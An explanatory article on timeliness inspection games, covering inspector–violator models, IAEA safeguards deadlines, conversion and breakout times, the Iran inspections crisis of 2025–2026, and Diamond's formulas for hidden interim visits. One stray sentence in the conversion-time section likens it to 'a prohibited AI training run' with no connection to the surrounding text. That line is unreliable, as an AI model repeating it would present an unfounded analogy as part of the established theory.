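# Timeliness inspection games: how soon a treaty violation is detected, and whether that is soon enough

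## What an inspection game about time is

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector, who checks whether an agreement is being kept, and an operator, who is bound by the agreement but may gain from breaking it. The agreement can be an arms-control treaty, a pollution limit or the fare rules of a railway. The inspector lacks the staff or money to check everything, and the operator can plan a violation around the checks he expects. This planning distinguishes an inspection game from ordinary quality control, where faults happen by accident.

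A timeliness inspection game is about when the inspector finds a violation. An inspector who learns in December that plutonium left a store in January has detected the theft, but eleven months late, and by then the plutonium may be in a weapon. The fullest account of these games is *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph written partly in support of nuclear inspections.

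### The set-up

An inspection game about time covers a single facility over a fixed period, the reference interval, which is usually a calendar year. There is a thorough inspection at the start of the interval and another at the end. The second, called the final inspection, finds any violation not yet detected. In nuclear safeguards it is the physical inventory verification, a full check of the material on site. Between the two, the inspector makes a small number k of interim inspections, which are lighter and quicker. The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to the inspection that finds it.

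The only purpose of interim inspections is to shorten the delay between a violation and its detection. Without them, a violation that begins on the first day of the year goes undetected for twelve months. Frequent visits would solve the problem, but Avenhaus and Canty (1996) point out in *Interim Inspection* that such visits require too much staff and travel money. The inspector therefore has only a few visits, and the theory is about when to make them.

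In the basic model, the operator also knows how many interim inspections there will be, because the treaty or agreement normally fixes the number. He starts one violation. Inspections take no time, and a violation that begins at the moment of an inspection cannot be detected until the next one. The game ends when the inspector finds the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that the perfect final inspection is an idealisation, since a real one can also miss a violation, though less often than an interim inspection does.

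### Three measures of a schedule

Suppose the interval is twelve months and the inspector has one interim visit, at the end of month 3, 6 or 9. The operator can start a violation at the beginning of the year or right after any of these dates. The two choices determine the detection delay, in months, as follows.

| Violation starts | Visit at month 3 | Visit at month 6 | Visit at month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
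| Month 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Month 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Month 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The 9 in the second row, for example, comes from a violation that begins just after the inspector leaves in month 3 and lasts until the final inspection. The example resembles the schedule at European stores of spent reactor fuel, which have a yearly inventory check and allow for interim inspections every three months.

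The chance that the inspector ever detects the violation is useless for choosing inspection dates here, because it is 1 in every cell of the table. The final inspection finds whatever the interim visit did not, so the chance would still be 1 if the inspector skipped the interim visit.

The expected detection delay is a better measure. If the inspector always comes at month 6, the operator does best to start the violation at month 0 or month 6, and either gives him a six-month delay. If the inspector instead draws month 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability, the operator does best to start at month 0 or month 3, and the average delay is again six months. If delay is all that matters, the two schedules are equally good against an operator who picks the best moment.

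Now suppose that the violation succeeds unless the inspector detects it within three months. This limit is called the critical time, and detection within it is called timely detection. The fixed visit at month 6 gives no chance of timely detection if the violation starts at month 0, because the inspector arrives three months too late. With the random draw, a violation that starts at month 0, 3 or 6 is detected in time with probability one third, and one that starts at month 9 is always detected in time by the final inspection. Schedules with the same expected delay can therefore give very different chances of timely detection.

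### Why no fixed date is best

Each extra month of delay in detecting a violation is a gain for the operator and an equal loss for the inspector. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

Suppose each player picks a definite date and the other finds out. If the inspector chooses month 6, the operator starts at month 0 and gets six months before detection. Knowing this, the inspector would move its visit to month 3 and cut the delay to three months. The operator would then start just after month 3 and get nine months, so the inspector would go back to month 6. Every pair of dates gives at least one player a reason to change its date.

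The solution is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among the dates at random with fixed probabilities. There is always a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can improve his expected result by changing only his own. Such a pair is called a saddle point, and its expected payoff is the value of the game. With the right probabilities, the inspector can keep the expected delay from exceeding this value whatever the operator does, and the operator can keep it from falling below the value whatever the inspector does. The inspector therefore loses nothing by publishing these probabilities, as long as the date drawn stays secret.

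For the table above, the value is five and a half months, half a month less than with a fixed mid-year visit. The inspector achieves this by visiting at month 3 with probability 1/3, at month 6 with probability 1/2 and at month 9 with probability 1/6. But if a violation starts at month 6, the chance of a visit within three months is then only 1/6, against 1/3 under the equal draw. The schedule with the shortest expected delay is therefore worse for timely detection, so an inspector has to know which of the two it cares about before choosing a schedule.

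The answer also depends on rules that look like technicalities. Avenhaus and Krieger solved the same game again, this time assuming that a visit catches a violation that starts at the same moment. The operator can then no longer start a violation at the time of a visit and go undetected until a later one. The value falls from five and a half months to four, and the best probabilities change. This is why they number and list every assumption, and complain in their preface that many earlier papers did not.

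### Why the modeller assumes that the operator cheats

In the basic delay game, the operator chooses when to start a violation but not whether to commit one. This sounds odd, and perhaps insulting, because states and firms usually accept inspections voluntarily. But inspections would have no purpose if inspectors assumed good faith. Avenhaus and Krieger defend the assumption with a comparison that the safeguards expert Grümm made in 1983. Airport security has to treat every handbag as one that might contain forbidden goods, without suspecting any particular passenger.

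There is also a more practical reason to assume that the operator will violate: the model then needs only technical quantities, such as the possible dates, the number of visits, and the probability that an inspector misses the violation during a visit. If the operator may also comply, the modeller must assign values to what the operator gains from an undetected violation and loses if caught. These are political quantities, and in many applications nobody can estimate them except very roughly.

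The bare delay game assumes that the operator always cheats, so it cannot show whether inspections deter cheating. But it does show what he could get by cheating, which we need to know to work out when compliance is his best choice. In the quarterly example, Avenhaus and Krieger let the operator comply if he prefers, and found that the inspector's probabilities from the cheating-only game remain a best plan whether or not he does. The inspector can therefore use them without estimating anyone's gains or losses. This result does not hold in every model, and false alarms in particular can make it fail.

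### Four choices that define a model

Papers on inspection over time often look alike and reach different answers, usually because they differ in one of four choices.

The choice with the largest consequences is the inspector's aim. In a delay game (called "playing for time" in the literature), the payoff is the detection delay itself, so every month counts the same. In a critical-time game, a delay one day over the limit is as bad as a delay of a year. Avenhaus and Krieger trace both aims to a single sentence in a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear plants, which lists as objectives the "timely detection" of diverted material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". In a critical-time game, the modeller also divides the reference interval into L periods, each as long as the critical time, and drops the fixed opening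 and final inspections. A guaranteed discovery at the end of the year has no role because a late discovery would not help the inspector.

In a discrete-time model, like the quarterly example, visits and violations can happen only on fixed dates, while in a continuous-time model they can happen at any moment. Discrete time is closer to how inspectorates work, since, as Avenhaus and Krieger remark, there may be nobody to let an inspector in during the middle of the night. Continuous time is easier to handle mathematically, especially when inspections can make errors. The two kinds of model are closely related, and *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) works out the connection for one interim visit.

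The modeller must also decide who can react during the interval. If inspections are hidden, as with remote sensors, the operator has to fix his starting date in advance. If they are visible, he can wait until the inspector leaves and then decide. The inspector may likewise fix all its dates at the outset or choose each one after the previous visit, which requires its staff to be quite flexible. These choices give four variants. With a single interim visit, the inspector gains nothing from flexibility because it has nothing left to schedule after that visit, but the operator's flexibility can still matter.

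The simplest models assume perfect inspections. More realistic ones include a probability β that an inspection misses a violation under way. This suits inspections that count or check items in a random sample. An inspector who tests half the seals in a store may not reach the broken one, but will not declare an intact seal broken. Inspections that rely on measurement can also raise false alarms, with probability α, because instrument readings vary. Setting a very high alarm threshold does not solve this problem, since pushing α towards zero generally pushes β towards one. False alarms hurt both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the modeller needs the political quantities after all.

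Avenhaus and Krieger count 36 possible kinds of model along these lines. Theorists have solved some in full generality, others only for two or three visits, and a number not at all. For example, there is hardly any literature on critical-time games in which only one player can react.

### From test bans to a general theory

The field began during the Cold War. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events out of a longer series. In one example, a ban on nuclear tests, the events are seismic tremors, and a cheating state may try to hide a test among them. Avenhaus and Krieger think this was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Under their classification it is a critical-time game, because the outcome depends on whether the inspector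 examines the right event, not on how long a test stays secret afterwards.

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, divide the later work by the treaties it addressed. Until about 1968, theorists studied the test ban, mostly through pure game theory with little attention to measurement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, shifted interest to material accountancy, which compares how much nuclear material a plant should hold with how much it does hold. Because these measurements are never exact, theorists added statistics to their models. From 1985 the work turned to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and to the apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

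Delay games also have roots in engineering. In 1982 Diamond studied how to schedule checks on a machine that may fail unnoticed, when the damage grows until the next check. He planned for a failure at the worst possible moment, which makes the problem a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent. The same mathematics was then applied to operators who deliberately choose the worst moment. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended his single-inspection model to allow for inspection errors. By then, interest in interim visits had grown, after the IAEA agreed wider inspection rights, the Additional Protocol, in the 1990s.

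By 2020 there were so many models, some of them only in dissertations and technical reports, that Avenhaus and Krieger wrote their monograph largely to organize them. They also added nine new models to fill gaps. They say that the nuclear work grew out of practitioners' questions and that some of it gives concrete advice. They found no published account of a real application of the many papers on customs officers and smugglers, though they suspect that confidential applications exist. They also think that inspectorates for treaties other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made too little use of these games.

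## The critical time in nuclear safeguards

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that states are not using civil nuclear material for weapons. Both families of game are based on the IAEA's 1972 model agreement with states. Under this agreement, inspectors are to detect in time the "diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for a weapon or for a purpose unknown to the inspectors. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reprints this passage of the agreement.

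"Timely" detection implies a deadline, as in a critical-time game, while the risk of "early" detection grows with every day the inspector saves, as in a delay game. The model agreement did not quantify either word. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, had to supply the numbers. According to Cochran, the group identified four terms that needed a figure: significant quantities, timely detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its figures in 1977. "Early" was not on the list, so the official numbers suit the critical-time game much better than the delay game.

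Despite the figures, Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, found a wide range of views on how to define timeliness and how much of it the IAEA needed. They also observed that many member states had come to care more about assurance that no diversion had happened than about deterring one.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives the current definitions. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in processing and are not critical masses.

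Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon, and it depends on the material's initial form. For a prohibited AI training run, the counterpart is the time the run takes. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2002) defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and wanted it to approximately match the conversion time. A timeliness goal was the target detection time for a category of material, and planners used it to work out how often to inspect.

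| Material at the start | Conversion time (2001 and 2022) | Timeliness goal (2001 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are the same in both editions, but the 2022 edition no longer lists the goals among the IAEA's safeguards concepts. The old goal equals the upper end of the conversion time for irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, but for metal it is three to four times as long as the conversion time. Most of the criticism is about that gap.

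The IAEA's estimates of conversion times assume that a state already has the conversion and manufacturing plants, has tested the processes, for example with dummy components, and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They are far too short for a state that has prepared nothing. The estimates also leave out the time to carry the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon afterwards.

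The timeliness goals concern abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once. A state can also remove small amounts over many months, which inspectors look for mainly in the periodic balance of the accounts. The IAEA gives interim inventory verification as an example of a check that can reveal an abrupt diversion. In the games, this check is the interim inspection, and a state that diverts abruptly is the operator, who starts one violation at a time he chooses.

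The figures also determine the number of periods, L, in a critical-time game. With a reference interval of a year, a critical time of three months gives L = 4, as in the quarterly example. One month gives 12, and the ten-day conversion time of metal gives about 36. An inspector who wants to be certain of timely detection has to inspect once in every critical time. At a store of metal, moving the deadline from the one-month goal to the ten-day conversion time therefore roughly triples the number of inspections.

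### What has to fit inside the deadline

Finding a diversion on the last day of the conversion time is of little use, because somebody still has to act on the discovery. If governments are to stop a weapon before its parts are ready, five delays have to fit inside the conversion time:

wait for an inspection + access + analysis + decision + response ≤ conversion time

The games describe only the wait, so the critical time in a game should be the conversion time minus the delays for access, analysis, decision and response. Suppose a state diverts spent fuel and needs 90 days to convert it. If those four delays took 60 days together (an invented figure), the inspector would have 30 days to find the diversion, and the game would divide the year into 12 periods instead of 4.

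Under the 1972 model agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants and sealed stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. At other facilities, including reactors, it gives a week's notice. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already working at the same site.

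Most of these periods are short compared with the conversion times, and their main effect is to warn the operator. The IAEA's list of known ways to hide a diversion includes borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and obstructing the inspectors.

Inspectors can see a broken seal at once, but a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder has to measure what it holds, which can take much longer. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) estimate that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment and resolving discrepancies. They therefore consider weekly inventories impractical, although the safeguards expert Marvin Miller had shown in 1990 that weekly accounts could reveal an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity of plutonium.

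Even a finished inventory may not show whether material was diverted. Powder sticks to pipes and filters, so some material is usually unaccounted for, and sometimes it can be found only by dismantling the equipment. Until it is found, inspectors cannot tell diversion from residue. They may raise a false alarm if they act at once, or miss the deadline if they wait until they are sure.

Governments decide whether to act. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the procedure in the IAEA's Statute. The inspectors determine whether the state has complied, and the director general reports any breach to the Board of Governors, on which member states sit. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or order military action.

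### Breakout time

Public debate about enrichment often focuses on a different figure, the breakout time. This is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, counted from when it starts using its enrichment plants for that purpose. It does not include the one to three weeks the state would then need to turn the uranium into metal and shape the parts. For low enriched uranium, the IAEA's conversion time of 3 to 12 months covers both enrichment and making the parts.

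Breakout time depends mainly on how far the state has already enriched its uranium. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. By Cochran's figures, producing 25 kg of uranium at 93.5 per cent takes about 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, or about 900 starting from reactor fuel at 4 per cent and leaving waste at 2 per cent. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need thirteen months from natural uranium and about nine weeks from reactor fuel. The formula behind these figures gives roughly 70 units, or five days at the same plant, starting from uranium at 60 per cent and leaving waste at 20 per cent.

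These are ideal figures, which ignore the time it takes to rearrange the plant. That time can be short for centrifuges. Cochran cites Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant reaches full production within hours of a change, whereas older gaseous diffusion plants needed months.

When a state breaks out openly, the date of the next inspection matters less than how fast other governments can respond. Kuperman and colleagues exclude open breakout from their study for a related reason. They assign it to other national and international measures, and their test is whether safeguards catch secret removals.

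### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report of November 2026. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. At the time, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the IAEA document behind CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. At 60 per cent, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The old one-month goal applies because the enrichment is far above the 20 per cent threshold.

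The attacks stopped all inspections. In a statement to the Board that September, published by the IAEA (2025), director general Rafael Grossi called the suspension inevitable and announced an agreement with Iran, signed in Cairo, on how to resume. In November he reported inspections, with advance notice, at almost all undamaged facilities in Tehran, in remarks carried by IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. But the bombed sites stayed closed, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors had lost sight of the stockpile five months earlier, so by the old goal the check was four months late.

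A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that September but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years. In a report of 13 November 2026, seen by Bloomberg, the IAEA still could not locate the 440.9 kg or about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

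The referral came fifteen months after the IAEA lost access to the material, against a goal of one month for detection alone. The IAEA knew from the first day that it could not see the material. It spent almost all of the fifteen months negotiating access and deciding how to respond to the refusal, so a better inspection schedule would not have shortened the delay.

The standard models leave out open-ended delays like the one in Iran. In a delay game the final inspection takes place whatever the operator does, so the delay cannot exceed the reference interval. By November 2026 inspectors had been away from Iran's stockpile for seventeen months, and nobody could say when they would return. The situation also fits neither of the two outcomes in a critical-time game, since the IAEA has not found a diversion and cannot rule one out.

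Iran blames the attacks and argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. In a joint statement with China and Russia in November 2026, reproduced in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, Iran noted that it had authorised all the inspections scheduled at Bushehr that year. The IAEA holds, as CNA reported a year earlier, that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

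How fast Iran could now build a weapon is uncertain. Iranian officials say that damage from the strikes has stopped enrichment, and Grossi said in 2025 that the strikes had set the country back considerably. The IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks, which assumes every plant is in place, may well be too short for Iran today. But inspectors cannot check what remains. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, cites a Reuters report on an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant or confirmed its location.

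### Are the goals too long?

Cochran accepts the IAEA's conversion time for metal but rejects its timeliness goal. He checks that time, 7–10 days, against Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. By his estimate, the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had made barely enough uranium by 14 July 1945, and the last finished parts left by air on 26 July. Allowing two days for shipping the metal to Los Alamos, he infers that the laboratory made the last parts in nine days or less. With a month between inspections, a well-prepared state could do the same with about three weeks to spare.

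Shortening the goal would not satisfy him either. Even a month, he argues, is too short for the IAEA's staff to write a report, for the Board to take it to the Security Council and for diplomats to apply pressure. If he is right, decision and response alone use up the conversion time, leaving none for the wait before detection, so no inspection schedule can give timely warning. He therefore wants to bar states without nuclear weapons from possessing a significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, from running enrichment plants, and from reprocessing spent fuel to extract its plutonium, even on a small scale.

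He also finds the three-month goal for spent fuel too generous where a state already reprocesses it. A reprocessing plant's accounts are uncertain by 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through, so a state with a large plant could take a significant quantity of separated plutonium in about a month without detection. It would then start from the second row of the table. Kuperman and colleagues give a similar figure. At a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, accountancy can detect a loss with 95 per cent confidence only if it reaches 246 kg of plutonium, more than thirty significant quantities. Extra visits do not help if the inspectors' measurements are too imprecise to detect a loss.

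One reply is that the critics treat guidelines as requirements. In 1977 the advisory group offered its figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Cochran himself reports this, adding that actual inspections are less frequent than the goals imply because money is short and member states resist. The reply shows that the IAEA breaks no promise when it inspects late, but not that a monthly visit to a store of metal would give warning in time.

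The conversion time of 7–10 days assumes that a state has secretly built and tested everything except the nuclear parts. If no secret plants exist, conversion takes longer, and less frequent inspections may be enough. The IAEA followed this reasoning in the 2001 edition of its glossary, which allowed longer timeliness goals for states that had accepted the Additional Protocol and in which it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA now calls this finding the broader conclusion, and drew the first one in 1999.

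Kuperman and colleagues doubt that this finding justifies fewer checks. The IAEA would have to be confident that it would discover every secret plant in the country and that nobody would ship the material to a second country for processing. Centrifuges make secret plants difficult to find. Cochran quotes Miller's estimate that a plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year would probably need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor. The disagreement over the goals is therefore largely about how well the IAEA can find hidden plants, and visiting the declared ones more often does little to resolve it.

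### From fixed goals to state-level plans

The IAEA used conversion times to set deadlines under its Safeguards Criteria, which it wrote between 1988 and 1995. The Criteria prescribe what inspectors should check at each type of facility, and how often. The IAEA assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material, regardless of its actual industry. A country with one power reactor therefore faces the same deadline for the same material as a country with a large nuclear industry.

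After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activities in the 1990s in some states that had accepted full safeguards, the IAEA began to look at each state as a whole. Since 2014 it has based all its plans, called state-level safeguards approaches, on an analysis of the paths by which a particular state could acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. A state might, for example, divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts consider which paths are technically plausible and do not judge the state's intentions. The planners also consider six factors, including the state's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation.

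In the 2001 edition, detection time was the longest acceptable time between a diversion and its detection. The 2022 edition accordingly redefines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on one of these paths. The deadline can therefore differ between states that hold the same material, and between paths within one state. An inspector who misses the diversion may still be in time if he finds the hidden reprocessing that follows it.

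The planners set performance targets instead of a fixed goal for each material. The IAEA's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. That is almost exactly the payoff of a critical-time game, so there is still a deadline. Cochran could compare the old goals with the conversion times because the IAEA had published both, but the state-level approaches are internal documents, so an outside critic cannot check whether the time they allow for detection is short enough. For states without a state-level approach, the IAEA still relies mainly on the Criteria.

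## The shortest expected delay when inspections are hidden

The IAEA never put a number on "early" detection, but a delay game has a value, which is the shortest expected delay that the inspector can guarantee with a given number of visits. Diamond found this value for any number of hidden visits in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982). His work built on the worst-case inspection schedules that Derman published in 1961.

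Hidden inspections are not unusual. Rothenstein and Zamir give the example of an environment ministry that tests rivers for sewage. A plant that discharges waste cannot tell when someone takes a sample unless the ministry raises an alarm.

### One visit at any moment

Suppose the reference interval runs from time 0 to time t0. The operator starts his violation at time s, and the inspector makes its one interim visit at time t1. Both choose in advance, and neither knows the other's choice. The visit can take place at any moment, not just at the end of a quarter, and it finds any violation under way. The detection delay is then:

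- t1 − s, if the violation starts before the visit;
- t0 − s, if it starts at the moment of the visit or later.

As in the quarterly example, the operator can exploit any fixed inspection date. The inspector's best fixed date is the middle of the interval, which still allows a delay of 0.5 t0. If the operator started the violation at a fixed time, an inspector who knew that time could come a moment later and cut the delay to almost nothing. Both players therefore have to randomise.

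Drawing any day of the year with equal probability is again no better than a fixed visit in the middle, because an operator who starts on the first day still goes undetected for half a year on average. To do better, the inspector has to come earlier than mid-year on average. But the earlier the visit, the longer a violation that starts after it can continue before the final inspection, so the inspector has to balance this risk against that of a violation on the first day.

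### The inspector's probabilities

The right balance makes the operator indifferent between all the starting times he might use. Let q(t) be the probability density of the visit time, so that the visit falls in a short interval of length dt around t with probability q(t)dt.

Consider an operator who postpones his start from s to s + ds. If the visit does not fall in that short stretch, the violation ends when it would have ended anyway, and he loses ds of delay. With probability q(s)ds, the visit does fall in the stretch. He then escapes an inspection that would have caught him almost at once, and the violation continues until the final inspection. That gains him t0 − s. Postponing makes no difference to him if the gain and the loss are equal:

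q(s)(t0 − s) = 1, so q(s) = 1/(t0 − s)

The density rises over time because an operator who starts later gains less from escaping the visit. In a 365-day year, the probability of a visit is about 1 in 365 on the first day and 1 in 183 on a day in the middle of the year.

Adding up the density gives the probability that the visit has taken place by time t, which is the natural logarithm of t0/(t0 − t). This reaches 1 when the time left is t0/e, where e is about 2.718. The inspector therefore never comes after the cut-off

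t* = t0(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.632 t0

If the operator starts the violation at the cut-off, the visit has already taken place, and the violation goes undetected until the final inspection, t0 − t* = t0/e later. Every earlier start gives the same expected delay, so the value of the game is t0/e, or about 0.368 t0. Over a year that is 134 days, compared with 183 days for an announced visit at mid-year.

Neither player gains by acting after the cut-off. An operator who starts a violation later is sure to escape the interim visit, but the final inspection is then less than t0/e away. If no violation starts after the cut-off, inspecting later only gives a violation already under way more time. Rothenstein and Zamir proved that in any equilibrium both players stop acting at a common time before the end of the interval.

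They also assume that a visit detects a violation that starts at the same moment. This assumption changed the answer with quarterly dates, but it does not matter in continuous time, because two moments drawn in this way almost never coincide. For perfect inspections, they get the same value as Diamond.

### Why the operator often starts at once

The operator's plan follows from the same reasoning. He has to start at such times that the inspector has no reason to prefer one date before the cut-off to another. Let P(t) be the probability that the violation has started by time t, and p(t) its density. An inspector who postpones the visit by dt adds dt to the delay if a violation is already under way, which has probability P(t). With probability p(t)dt the violation starts during the postponement. The visit then finds it almost at once instead of missing it, which saves t0 − t. The two effects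 cancel when

P(t) = p(t)(t0 − t)

The solution is P(t) = t0/[e(t0 − t)], which reaches 1 at the cut-off. Since P(0) = 1/e, the operator starts immediately with probability 37 per cent. He spreads the remaining 63 per cent over the time up to the cut-off, with a density that rises towards the end.

The violator needs this large probability of starting at once because an early visit is useful to the inspector only if a violation may already be under way. If he never started at once, the inspector would stop making very early visits. The violator would then want to start on the first day, because detection would take a long time.

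The probability that a violation starts immediately equals the value of the game as a share of the interval. A visit at the beginning catches only a violation that started at once, while a visit at the cut-off t* catches every violation. The later visit lets an immediate violation run for t* longer but ends every other violation t0 − t* sooner. Since the inspector must be indifferent between these two visits, P(0) × t* = (1 − P(0)) × (t0 − t*), which gives P(0) = (t0 − t*)/t0.

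Over a year, the violation starts on day 96 and the visit comes on day 134, on average. These averages predict any one year poorly, because the violation is far more likely to start on the first day than on any other.

### A calendar with few dates

Most inspectorates can inspect only at certain times of the year. Krieger solved the game for a single visit on one of N possible dates, spread evenly over the interval. His values, converted here to months for a one-year interval, show how much the inspector gains from having more possible dates, even with only one visit.

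| Possible dates for the visit | Expected delay (share of the interval) | Expected delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 6.0 |
| 3 (quarterly) | 0.458 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.414 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.392 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.371 | 4.5 |
| Any moment | 0.368 | 4.4 |

A dozen dates bring most of the benefit. An inspectorate with few dates should not draw a time from the continuous solution and inspect on the nearest available date. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) suggest this as a practical compromise in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, but Krieger had warned two years earlier that the continuous probabilities cannot replace the discrete ones, even when there are many dates.

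The warning is justified for quarterly dates. Rounding to the nearest date puts the visit at month 3 with probability 47 per cent, at month 6 with 51 per cent and at month 9 with 2 per cent. An operator who starts a violation right after month 6 can expect a delay of 5.9 months. The best quarterly plan limits the expected delay to 5.5 months, and always visiting at month 6 limits it to 6.0, so rounding loses most of the benefit of randomising. With daily dates the error is at most about a day, so rounding is harmless.

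More inspection dates can also burden a plant. At European stores of spent fuel, the IAEA's inspectors can join the quarterly visits of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Under the continuous schedule, the plant would have to receive the two inspectorates on different days, so Avenhaus and Krieger stop short of recommending it, although its expected delay is shorter.

### Several visits

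With k visits, an operator who escapes one visit can continue the violation only until the next, not until the final inspection. The best date for each visit therefore depends on the date of the one after it.

Diamond dealt with this by working backwards. Let t1 be the last interim visit, t2 the one before it, and so on back to tk, the first. The dates come from a series of functions h1, h2, h3 and so on, where h1(x) = e^x and each later function satisfies two conditions:

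- hn′(x) = hn(x) − hn−1(x), where hn′ is the rate at which hn changes;
- hn(0) = hn−1(1).

The first condition is the old indifference condition in a new form. The left side stands for the delay the operator loses by starting a little later, and the right side for what he gains if he thereby escapes visit n and the violation runs until visit n − 1. The second condition divides the time up to the cut-off into adjoining windows, one for each visit, so that one window ends where the next begins. The next two functions are

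h2(x) = e^x (e − x)

h3(x) = ½ e^x (2e² − 2e − 2ex + x²)

The expected delay is t0/hk(1). Since h1(1) = 2.718, h2(1) = 4.671 and h3(1) = 6.667, it is 0.368 t0 for one visit, 0.214 t0 for two and 0.150 t0 for three. As before, 1/hk(1) is also the probability that the operator starts the violation at once, and the last possible visit comes one expected delay before the final inspection.

These numbers have a simpler meaning. If one keeps adding random numbers between 0 and 1, hk(1) is the average count needed for the total to exceed k. Each number adds one half on average, and for large k the total overshoots by about one third, so the count is about 2(k + 1/3). This explains Diamond's approximation for the expected delay:

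t0/(2k + 2/3)

The error shrinks exponentially as k grows. The formula gives 0.375 instead of 0.368 for one visit, and is correct to three decimals for two or three.

If the operator knows the dates, the inspector's best plan is to space the visits evenly, so that a violation goes undetected for at most t0/(k + 1). Hiding the dates cuts the expected delay by 26 per cent with one visit, 36 per cent with two and 40 per cent with three. The reduction approaches one half as visits become more frequent, because the gaps between them become nearly equal and an operator who does not know the dates starts, on average, halfway through a gap. To bring the expected delay below 30 days in a year, an inspector needs six hidden visits or twelve announced ones.

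### One random number for all the dates

The inspector does not draw the k dates separately. It draws a single number u, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and calculates every date from it:

tn = t0 [1 − hn(1 − u)/hk(1)]

If there are two visits in a 365-day year and the draw is u = 0.5, then h2(0.5) = 3.657, h1(0.5) = 1.649 and h2(1) = 4.671. The first visit is on day 365 × (1 − 3.657/4.671) = 79 and the second on day 365 × (1 − 1.649/4.671) = 236. The table gives the dates for three possible draws.

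| Visits | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 | Last possible visit | Expected delay (days) | Delay if announced and evenly spaced (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 144 | 217 | 231 | 134 | 183 |
| 2 | 16, 173 | 79, 236 | 139, 279 | 287 | 78 | 122 |
| 3 | 11, 120, 230 | 55, 165, 275 | 99, 207, 304 | 310 | 55 | 91 |

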